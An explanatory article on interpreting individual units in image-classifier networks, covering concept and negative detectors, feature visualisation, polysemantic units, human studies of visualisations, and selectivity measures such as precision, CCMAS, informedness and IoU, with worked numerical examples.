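# Kinds of neuron specialisation in deep networks: concept detectors, negative detectors and low-activation units

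## What a unit is and what it means to give it a role

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small computing elements, usually called neurons or, more neutrally, units. Training adjusts all the units together until the network's outputs are good enough. No programmer decides what each unit should do, so researchers who want to know what the network has learned must work it out afterwards. One way is to inspect the units one at a time and give each a role. A concept detector has high values when some nameable thing, such as a car or a curve, is in the picture. A negative detector has lower values when a particular thing is present. A low-activation unit has small values on almost every input, even though training keeps pushing it to change.

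Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used a technique they called activation maximisation, which searches for the input pattern, of a fixed overall strength, that maximises a chosen unit's activation. They tested it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of their nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern, and they concluded that single units could be interpreted. Later work matched units to a list of concepts. For example, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) labels each unit of a scene classifier with the object whose outline best overlaps the image regions where the unit is active. In the same year, *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, opened a series in the online journal Distill that traced by hand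 units of one image classifier, InceptionV1, and the weights between them.

Researchers have no standard list of roles for units. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their field lacked agreement even on its objects of study. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) find that words such as "feature" and "mechanism" still stand for different quantities in different papers. "Concept detector", "negative detector" and "low-activation unit" are also working labels, so anyone who uses them has to define what they measured.

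### From weighted sum to activation

A unit takes the values that arrive from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is its pre-activation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The unit then applies an activation function to z and passes on the result, called its activation. Many image classifiers use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero: a = max(0, z).

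*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example without a bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another unit in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its pre-activation is −3.018 and its activation is zero. A pre-activation of −0.001 would also give an activation of zero, so the activation alone does not show whether the unit was close to firing or strongly inhibited. Authors differ on whether they report the pre-activation or the activation. Erhan and colleagues mention in a footnote that by "activation" they mean the sum before the function is applied.

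Most image classifiers are built from convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results form a grid called a channel. The notes for Stanford's course on vision networks, CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, give the example of the network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its first layer has 96 filters. Each has 363 weights and one bias, covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and produces a grid of 55 by 55 values, or 3,025 activations per image. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" for a single position in the grid. Here a unit is the whole channel, since all its positions share one set of weights. To get one number per image, a researcher must choose how to summarise the grid, for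 example by its average or its maximum. The choice can change the result, since a small car in a corner can give a high maximum and a low average.

### Three places to measure a gradient

Training aims to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as some quantity changes. "The gradient of a unit" is ambiguous because the quantity could be the unit's activation, a weight into it or a weight out of it, and these gradients can differ greatly.

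Suppose a ReLU unit has an activation of 0.03 on one image. Its only outgoing connection has a weight of 1.8 and leads to a unit whose pre-activation has a gradient of 0.5.

- The gradient for the activation is the outgoing weight times the gradient at the other end: 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.90.
- The gradient for the pre-activation is also 0.90, because the unit is on. If its pre-activation were negative, ReLU would block the signal and this gradient would be zero.
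- The gradient for an incoming weight is the value that the weight carries times the gradient for the pre-activation. For an incoming value of 2 it is 2 × 0.90 = 1.80.
- The gradient for the outgoing weight is the unit's own activation times the gradient at the other end: 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015.

So on this image, training changes the unit's incoming weights a lot and its outgoing weights very little. The last product explains why weights that leave low-activation units learn slowly, as described in *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning. In a convolutional layer, the gradients for a shared weight add up over all positions in the grid, so the total also depends on the size of the grid.

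### Four invented units

The table below shows invented figures for four units in one layer of an image classifier with ReLU. Each class column gives the unit's average activation over many images of that class. The last column gives the average absolute gradient for the unit's activation, so that positive and negative values do not cancel.

| Unit | Irish setter | Spaniel | Cat | Car | Boat | Average gradient |
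|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

Unit A looks like a concept detector for cars. Researchers have several measures of selectivity, or how far one class stands out from the rest, and most of these measures would probably agree on figures this lopsided.

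Unit B is high for Irish setters. Its activation is about 1.5 on images unrelated to dogs and drops almost to zero on spaniels, as one would expect if something about spaniels suppressed it. The drop is visible only because the unit has a resting level above zero, which many units lack. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the Distill series, describes a unit of InceptionV1 that has a mean pre-activation of about −200 and fires in 11% of cases. ReLU hides any further suppression of such a unit, so only the pre-activations would show it.

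Unit C responds weakly to every class and has by far the largest gradient. It is not dead, since a dead unit outputs zero for every input tested, but whether it counts as dormant depends on the chosen threshold. Unlike the labels for A and B, its label doesn't name a concept. Its average for cars is twice its average for setters, so it might also be a weak car detector.

Unit D responds moderately to spaniels, cats and cars and little to setters and boats. None of the three labels fits.

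### What a label claims

Calling unit A a car detector can mean at least three things. It can mean that the unit's activation is high when there is a car in the image, which is a claim about correlation. It can mean that the car itself, rather than the road under it, raises the activation. Or it can mean that the network uses the unit to reach the answer "car".

The table supports only the correlation. To learn what causes the activation, someone has to change the input, for example by putting the car on a lawn or by erasing it and leaving the road. To learn what the network uses the unit for, someone has to change the unit and watch the output. Joshi and colleagues take from causal inference the general rule that observation supports claims about association, while claims about effects need an intervention. They also argue that evidence from average effects does not settle the harder question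 of what would have happened on one particular input if the unit's value had been different.

Researchers can easily mistake correlation for cause. Many of the images that most excite the InceptionV1 unit just mentioned are photographs of clocks, so a researcher who saw only those images might call it a clock detector. *Curve Detectors* argues that it responds to curves, partly because bare drawings of curves excite its family of units strongly, in some cases to 24 standard deviations above the average. The paper treats the correlation as the easy part and argues separately that curves cause the firing, that the unit responds to curves of many sizes and colours, and that it has no important second function.

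Inferring how the network uses a unit from either of these is no safer. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They took 300 units whose descriptions had scored especially well. Of the test strings that fitted a description, 64% activated the unit, and of the strings that activated the unit, 50% fitted the description. They then replaced a unit's value with the value it had on a different input, to see whether the output changed as the description implied, and found no evidence that it did. The study tested one description method on one old model, so its percentages should not be applied to others. But it shows that a description can match a unit's activations well and still fail to explain how the network uses the unit. A unit may activate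 reliably for a concept but have little effect on the output, because its outgoing weights are tiny or other units carry the same information.

Sometimes there is good evidence that a network uses a unit. Feucht and Bau report that removing a single unit labelled "snow" from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) concludes that a description of a unit should cover both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the output.

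### One unit, two roles

Unit B appears to be both a detector for setters and a negative detector for spaniels, and the two roles are compatible. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a unit needs only a positive weight from a unit that responds to one concept and a negative weight from a unit that responds to another. Its output is high when the first concept is present without the second. With a bias of 1.5 and weights of +1 and −1, the outputs come close to row B. A setter signal of 3.3 gives 4.8; a spaniel signal of 3 gives −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero; and the absence of both signals gives 1.5.

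Responding negatively to some features can help a unit distinguish between similar things. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, ask how a network could build a banana unit that stays quiet for duck bills. Duck bills are also yellow and curved, so detecting those features is not enough, and some evidence against ducks would help. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) reports units in trained networks that fire for every image of certain classes and are inhibited by every image of certain others. Dog faces excite some of these units and inhibit others. Similarly, the images that push InceptionV1's curve unit furthest below zero contain curves turned more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation.

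### Units with several meanings

Unit D could be a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues give the standard example, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for something that cats and cars share but did not find it. The synthesised images showed whiskers and fur, and separately shiny car fronts. Such units are common. According to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), Mu and Andreas had earlier judged 31% of units polysemantic at their highest activations, though such a count depends on a person's opinion of which concepts are unrelated.

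Olah and colleagues found a unit in one layer of InceptionV1 that responds cleanly to cars. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that training produces it because it saves units, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

The layer then still represents the concept, but through a combination of units. Suppose a dog raises unit 1 to 3 and unit 2 to 1, while a car raises unit 1 to 1 and unit 2 to 3. Both units respond to both things, but three times unit 1 minus unit 2 gives 8 for the dog and 0 for the car, and three times unit 2 minus unit 1 gives 0 for the dog and 8 for the car. Researchers call such a weighted combination a direction. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are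 nearly at right angles. This lets it represent more concepts than it has units, with some interference between them.

However, a mixed response does not prove that a unit is polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) examined hidden units that fired for a variety of objects and left three explanations open: the unit mixes separate concepts, it is one part of a code spread over many units, or it responds to something abstract that all the images share, such as curved lines. InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right. These are different patterns but plainly one concept. The class averages for unit D fit any of these interpretations, and choosing among them requires looking at the individual images that raise and lower the unit's activation.

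## Finding the inputs that raise and lower a unit's activation

To find out what drives a unit, researchers usually choose a set of images, record the unit's response to each, look at images from every part of the response range, and synthesise new images that push the response to an extreme. Feature visualisation is the general term for finding or making inputs that produce extreme responses, although many papers use it only for synthetic images.

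### Choosing images and recording responses

Researchers can only find a unit's responses to the kinds of images they test. Someone who tested InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit only on photographs of pets would mistake it for a cat detector. Researchers often use the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs that were not used to train the network. Even a set this large lacks some things and shows others only alongside something else. Dog eyes, for example, usually appear with dog faces, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* This makes it hard to tell from photographs alone which of the two a unit detects.

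For each image, the researcher stores one number for the unit's pre-activation and one for its activation. Only the pre-activations are useful for ranking images at the low end, because ReLU sets all negative values to zero.

In a convolutional layer, it also matters whether a channel's values are averaged across positions before or after ReLU. Suppose a channel has pre-activations of 4 and −6 at two positions. Their average is −1, so the unit appears to have been off. After ReLU the values are 4 and 0, with an average of 2, so the unit fired somewhere in the image. Recording both averages avoids mistaking such a unit for an inactive one.

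### Looking at the whole range

Viewing the ten or twenty images that activate a unit most takes seconds and often suggests a description of the unit. The Distill article "Curve Detectors" also examines random images from equal-width bands across the full range of pre-activations for a curve unit in InceptionV1. The highest bands contained clear curves at the unit's preferred angle. Weakly positive bands contained curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and images with pre-activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs. One would expect this gradual change from a detector for a single concept.

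Other units respond strongly to one kind of image and weakly to another. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided the activations of units in ResNet-50, another image classifier, into eight bands and plotted which classes appeared in each. Unit 136 in one of the last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations come largely from dogs and similar animals. A researcher who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a snow detector and miss its response to dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds in every band, but to different kinds of birds at different strengths.

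The top few images may also not show everything a unit responds to. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* examined an output unit for grocery stores that responds to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier and to a shop front seen from the car park. If the first nine images all show fruit, the viewer misses the other kinds of scene. It therefore helps to collect several hundred images that strongly activate the unit and group them by similarity before choosing which to view.

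### Synthesising an image

A photograph contains many things at once. To isolate the pattern that drives a unit, researchers use activation maximisation. The algorithm looks for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and R(x) is a penalty, called a regulariser, that grows as the image becomes less natural. At each step, the algorithm computes how a small change in every pixel would change the bracketed quantity, and moves the pixels in the direction that increases it:

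x ← x + η · ∂[a(x) − R(x)]/∂x

The researcher has to choose the step size, η, and the number of steps. This method is called gradient ascent, and it uses the same kind of calculation as training but changes the pixels while the weights stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the version without R and notes that the problem is generally non-convex. The search may therefore end at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves even though a very different image would activate the unit more strongly.

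A unit with two inputs and pre-activation 2x₁ − x₂ illustrates the effect of the penalty. The gradient is (2, −1), so a search starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 first moves to (0.2, −0.1). Without a penalty, the gradient stays constant and the inputs grow in magnitude without limit. With the penalty R = ½(x₁² + x₂²), the gradient becomes (2 − x₁, −1 − x₂), which shrinks as the inputs grow, and the search settles at (2, −1). Doubling the penalty moves the end point to (1, −0.5), which is the same pattern at half the strength.

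Maximising the pre-activation is more practical than maximising the activation, because the activation's gradient is zero when the starting image leaves a ReLU unit switched off, and the search then cannot begin. Minimising the pre-activation produces images that suppress the unit.

In a deep network, the penalty affects the pattern as well as its strength. The space of possible images is so large that following the gradient alone produces images nobody can recognise. Researchers therefore add image priors, which are assumptions about what natural images look like. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* lists several: blurring the image between steps, penalising extreme pixel values, penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifting the image slightly at each step, and favouring patches that resemble patches of real photographs. These make the result easier to recognise, but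 some of what a viewer recognises may then come from the prior. For some of the regularised images for the grocery-store unit, the network's top classification was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second.

The starting image can also affect the result, even though most of Erhan and colleagues' random starts converged. To look for other facets of a hidden unit, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* clusters the 1,000 validation images that activate it most, averages the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre, and starts a separate search from each average. For the bell-pepper output, it clustered the training images of that class instead, and the searches produced red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. The researcher sets the number of clusters in advance, usually at ten, so ten images do not prove that the unit has ten facets.

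A synthetic image may also contain something that merely accompanies the concept. The images for InceptionV1's curve units show short lines at right angles to the curve. These lines may appear because many curved objects in photographs have them, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or they may be a by-product of how the network computes curves. The synthetic image alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

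### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations

Methods that describe units automatically often use only the few images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect this leaves out. They set the activation of each unit in ResNet-50 to zero, one unit at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they expressed the two changes as fractions of the network's total accuracy and total loss, then averaged them so that a positive number meant the unit had helped. They then ranked the images by the unit's activation and calculated what share of its total effect, ignoring signs, came from the highest-ranked images.

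The table gives the average shares. "First" is the first convolutional layer, and groups 1 to 4 are the successive groups of layers after it.

| Top images included | First | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.084% | 0.110% | 0.268% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 0.454% | 0.574% | 1.369% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 3.526% | 4.160% | 8.654% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
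| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 14.80% | 16.53% | 28.28% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 59.49% | 62.08% | 76.85% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The labelling method MILAN uses the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, which carry about 0.25% of the unit's effect. Another method, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100 in the configuration that Oikarinen and Weng examined, and these carry about 1.5%. An image among the top 15 has almost nine times the effect of an average image, but there are too few strongly activating images to account for most of what the unit does.

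The table shows that a description based on 15 images leaves nearly all of the unit's effect unexamined. Some of the remaining 99.7% may be a second role, like the dogs of unit 136, and some may be noise. The calculation does not show that the weaker activations have a meaning of their own, because it ignores signs, and thousands of tiny changes that partly cancel can therefore add up to a large share.

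To address the same problem, the Distill researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the unit's average output. Strong activations of the curve unit are too rare to see on a plot of frequencies, but by this measure clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the output.

### Describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts

If weaker activations count, a description should predict them as well. Oikarinen and Weng propose to describe a unit with several concepts, each with a weight:

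predicted activation = w₁ · P(dog) + w₂ · P(snow) + …

Here P(dog) is the probability that a person would find a dog in the image. If the weights were 2 for dogs and 5 for snow, an image with P(dog) = 0.9 and P(snow) = 0.1 would get a prediction of 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. An image with snow and no dog would get about 5. The formula therefore represents both roles of a unit like 136 and their different strengths.

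The method uses a table of how strongly each concept is present in each image, taken either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text. An algorithm fits the concept weights on 70% of the images, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. It then builds a description of up to ten concepts from those with the highest weights, adding a concept only if it raises the correlation between predicted and real activations on separate images by more than 0.02. Descriptions of late ResNet-50 units had between four and five concepts on average. Because the search takes its candidates from the highest weights, it is unlikely to pick a concept that lowers the activation, so the method is poorly suited to finding negative detectors.

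To compare descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to predict each unit's activations from its description, on 10,000 images that had not been used to write the descriptions. The average correlation with the real activations over the late units of ResNet-50 was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection (which labels units by their overlap with outlined objects) and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Weighted sums reached 0.29 with human labels and 0.38 with SigLIP. Part of SigLIP's advantage came from using related models to write and test the descriptions. With a test model from another family, its score fell to 0.30, which was still the highest.

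A correlation of 0.38 leaves about 86% of the variation in a unit's activation unexplained. A stricter test replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how closely the network's loss matched the original. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always inserting the unit's average, the best descriptions scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng mention weak descriptions and a weak test model as possible reasons for the low scores, but they suspect that many units have no short description. The method also ignores where in the image a concept appears, so it is less suitable for early layers.

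### Can people predict a unit from its images?

Researchers can also test visualisations on people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten participants saw images that strongly raised or lowered the activation of a unit in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the first images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident after seeing photographs first.

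A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the images that participants were shown. When shown one strongly activating image, they scored 64% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. When shown nine images from each end of the activation range, they scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. It is therefore worth showing images from the low end too, especially photographs. Experts in image classifiers did no better than laypeople, and units that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

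Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want an explanation of how a unit behaves on natural images. Supporters of synthetic images claim that these images isolate the cause of an activation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim in 2021. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

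People who had seen synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66 to 67% for those who had seen photographs or other alternatives and 60% for those who had seen no reference images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time. These results don't support the idea that synthetic images are better at revealing causes, but the squares were all the same size, so the test could have missed an advantage in finer detail.

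In both experiments the photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. People scored around 80% with photographs as references, and lower with synthetic images in every network where these were tested. Larger and newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. This agrees with the table for ResNet-50, where learning to recognise a unit's strongest images also teaches a person little about the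 rest of its behaviour.

### Do synthetic images show how a network handles photographs?

A synthetic image might excite a unit by a different route through the network than a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this on the output units of InceptionV1, whose correct classes are known. At each layer, they compared the activations caused by a synthetic image for a class with those caused by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two were about as dissimilar as activations from photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The check covered one visualisation method and the output units of one network, so hidden units may behave differently.

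Someone with access to a network can also rewire it so that its synthetic images show arbitrary patterns while its accuracy barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues built such networks. They also proved that, even without tampering, the inputs that give a function its highest and lowest values do not determine its values on other inputs. For example, two units might both reach their maximum of 10 on the same picture of a curve and their minimum of 0 on the same grey square, while one gives 9 for cats and 1 for cars and the other does the reverse. A perfect search for extremes would return identical images for both. Without further knowledge of the unit, nobody can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, 5, for every other image.

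The proof concerns worst-case guarantees. Units in trained networks may be more regular than the worst case, and the participants who scored 82% clearly learned something from synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always viewing them alongside photographs.

*VITAL* (2025) adjusts synthetic images through distribution alignment and reports better average scores than traditional methods on 90 hidden units. One of the scores is the difference between a unit's mean activation on the synthetic images and on control images. A high value shows that the synthetic images excite the unit, but a person may still be unable to use them to predict how the unit responds to photographs.

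### Combining several kinds of evidence

In the Distill study of curve units, agreement between independent methods makes the description of the units much stronger. The synthetic images for the units always showed curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. Photographs from different bands of activation showed a gradual transition from good curves to poor ones. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the wrong orientation and unrelated images. The four groups separated fairly cleanly by activation.

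The researchers used drawn images so that they could change one property at a time. When they varied the orientation and radius of a curve, each unit responded to many radii but only to a limited range of orientations. As they rotated a curve, one unit's activation fell while the next unit's rose, and the ten units in the layer together covered nearly all orientations. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the units less than rounded shapes did, which suggests that the units respond to a shape's curvature as well as its orientation.

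Each method made up for a weakness in another. The drawings ruled out clocks as the explanation, which the photographs could not do. The photographs showed that the units respond to curves in ordinary scenes, not only in artificial images. Some photographs activated the main unit although the researcher had found no curve in them. When the researchers traced the activation back to units in the previous layer, they found faint curves that he had overlooked in many of these photographs.

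The evidence also has weaknesses. One person sorted the images, and after hundreds of them he began to see curves that might have been afterimages. Tiny changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are fragile detectors. The study also took months instead of the planned week, and researchers will only ever study a few units this closely.

### What to record for each unit

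A shorter record is enough for most units, provided that another researcher could repeat the work from it:

- the network, the layer and the unit's number;
- the image set, its size, and any concepts that are known to be rare or missing in it;
- how the grid was reduced to one number, before and after ReLU;
- the average and spread of the pre-activations, and the percentage of images on which the unit fires;
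- the highest images, grouped by similarity, random samples from several middle bands, and the lowest images by pre-activation;
- for synthetic images, the quantity maximised, the regulariser, the step size, the number of steps, the starting images and every result, including those that nobody can interpret;
- the activation that each synthetic image reaches, next to the highest activation for any photograph;
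- the proposed description, how well it predicts activations on images that played no part in writing it, and the images that do not fit it.

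## Testing whether a unit detects a concept

Researchers can test a description of a unit, such as "responds to Monarch butterflies", on images with and without the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a common criterion, that a unit represents a concept if one can tell from its activation whether the concept is present. To apply it, a researcher usually picks an activation threshold and counts hits (images with the concept and activation above the threshold), misses (with the concept but below the threshold), false alarms (without the concept but above the threshold) and correct rejections (without the concept and below the threshold). Measures of selectivity combine these counts in different ways, and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit.

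Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded activations in its last three hidden layers. The first of these, conv5, is convolutional. The other two, fc6 and fc7, are fully connected, so each of their units gives a single value per image rather than a grid of values. The example here is unit 1199 in fc6, with the Monarch butterfly, one of the network's 1,000 classes, as the candidate concept. Only 1,241 of the correctly classified images, or one in 581, belong to that class.

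### Scores for a butterfly unit

Precision is the share of images above the threshold that contain the concept:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Gale and colleagues set the threshold so that only the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly exceed it. They took this threshold from a 2015 study that called a unit an object detector if people gave the same label to more than 75% of its top 60 images. For unit 1199, 59 of the 60 are Monarchs, a precision of 0.98.

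This measure rewards a clean top end and ignores the other 721,476 images. Recall is the share of the concept's images that the unit catches:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

At the same threshold, the recall is 59/1,241, or 0.05. Activations for the Monarch images are spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 of them are exactly zero. AlexNet still classified those 72 images correctly.

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, needs no threshold. It compares the average activation for the class, μ_A, with the average for everything else, μ_rest:

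CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

Unit 1199 has a CCMAS of 0.92. Its average activation for Monarchs is 39.2, which implies an average of about 1.6 for the other images. A high score requires a low average for other classes, but a few strongly activating images can account for the average of the class itself. Unit A in the table of invented units, which averages 6.3 for cars and far less for the other classes, scores 0.95. It would score the same if a tenth of the cars gave 63 and the rest gave zero. In AlexNet, the hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had only 11 images of the class among the 100 that activated it most.

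A unit can also have a high CCMAS for several classes. Unit 0 in fc7 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans are the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly. Conversely, Gale and colleagues constructed an example in which every image of one class activates a unit slightly more than any other image. The unit's CCMAS is only 0.06 because the other images also activate it strongly.

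Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class. It is highest when the unit completely separates the class from all others, and it depends heavily on the one image from another class that activates the unit most. Since one of unit 1199's top 60 images is not a Monarch, the unit can score at most 59/1,241, or 0.05. The highest score in the study was 0.08, from another unit that favours Monarchs.

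Informedness takes account of both kinds of error:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of images with the concept whose activation is above the threshold, and specificity is the share of images without it whose activation is below the threshold. Informedness is their sum minus 1, so a unit unrelated to the concept scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Researchers usually report the maximum informedness over all thresholds, which is 0.82 for unit 1199.

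The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises all thresholds at once. The curve plots recall against the share of other images above the threshold, as the threshold moves down. The area beneath it equals the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(a₊ > a₋) + ½ P(a₊ = a₋)

Here a₊ and a₋ are the activations for the two images. Gale and colleagues did not use this measure, but we can calculate a lower limit for unit 1199 from their counts. About 94% of Monarch images have a positive activation, and about 83% of all images have zero activation. In 0.94 × 0.83 = 78% of random pairs, the Monarch image has a positive activation and the other image has zero. Ties at zero add about 2 percentage points, so the AUC is at least 0.80.

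| Measure | What it rewards | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 60 | few outsiders among the strongest images | 0.98 |
| Recall, top 60 | few images of the class below the threshold | 0.05 |
| CCMAS | a class average far above the rest | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | images of the class that beat every outsider | at most 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | high recall and high specificity | 0.82 |
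| AUC | images of the class that beat a typical outsider | at least 0.80 |

The measures also agree poorly across units. The correlation between precision and CCMAS was 0.38, and maximum informedness had a correlation of 0.15 or less with the other measures. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues analysed in fc7, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision that high.

### How a rare class produces false alarms

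Despite an informedness of 0.82, most of the images above the corresponding threshold are not Monarchs. Specificity is the share of the 720,295 other images that fall below the threshold. If recall is 0.90, specificity is 0.92, so 8% of the other images lie above the threshold. That gives about 57,600 false alarms and 1,117 hits, so 98.1% of the images above the threshold are false alarms.

Gale and colleagues put the figure for unit 1199 at over 99%, which their own counts don't allow:

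- At most 1,241 − 72 = 1,169 Monarchs can lie above a threshold greater than zero, so recall is at most 0.942.
- With an informedness of 0.82, the share of other images above the threshold is recall − 0.82, which is at most 0.122.
- This gives at most 0.122 × 720,295, or about 87,900 false alarms.
- The largest possible share is therefore 87,900 / (87,900 + 1,169) = 98.7%.

A lower recall would make the share smaller, and rounding in the 0.82 does not change the result. The unit with the highest informedness in the study has the same problem. Gale and colleagues report over 99%, but an informedness of 0.91 for Monarchs allows at most 98.1%. The claim would hold for unit 1199 at a threshold of zero, since at least 120,417 of the 121,586 images that activate the unit, or 99.0%, are not Monarchs, but the informedness at that threshold is only about 0.77.

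The correction is small and leaves their argument intact. Many authors use "false alarm rate" for the share of images without the concept that lie above the threshold, which cannot exceed 18% at this informedness. The figures of 98 or 99% are instead the share of images above the threshold that lack the concept.

Precision depends on how common the concept is in the image set. If half of the images were Monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, would have a precision of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.08), or 92%. A reader can therefore conclude little from a unit's precision without knowing how common the concept was.

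### Overlap with outlined concepts

A convolutional unit also shows where in the image it is active. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) uses these locations to label units automatically. Its image set, Broden, covers almost 1,200 concepts. People or software have outlined most of them pixel by pixel, but labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image.

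For each unit, the method finds the activation that only 0.5% of all grid positions in all images exceed. It then enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the image and marks the region above this threshold. The score for a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the marked region, L is the outlined concept, and the sums run over the images. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with at least one concept exceeds 0.04, and it gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU.

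Suppose a unit marks 500 pixels, a concept covers 1,000, and 100 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 100/1,400, or 0.07, so the unit passes even though 80% of its marked region lies outside the concept and it misses 90% of the concept. A much higher cut-off would rule out large concepts, because each unit marks only a small region. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the IoU is at most 0.05 even when every marked pixel is correct.

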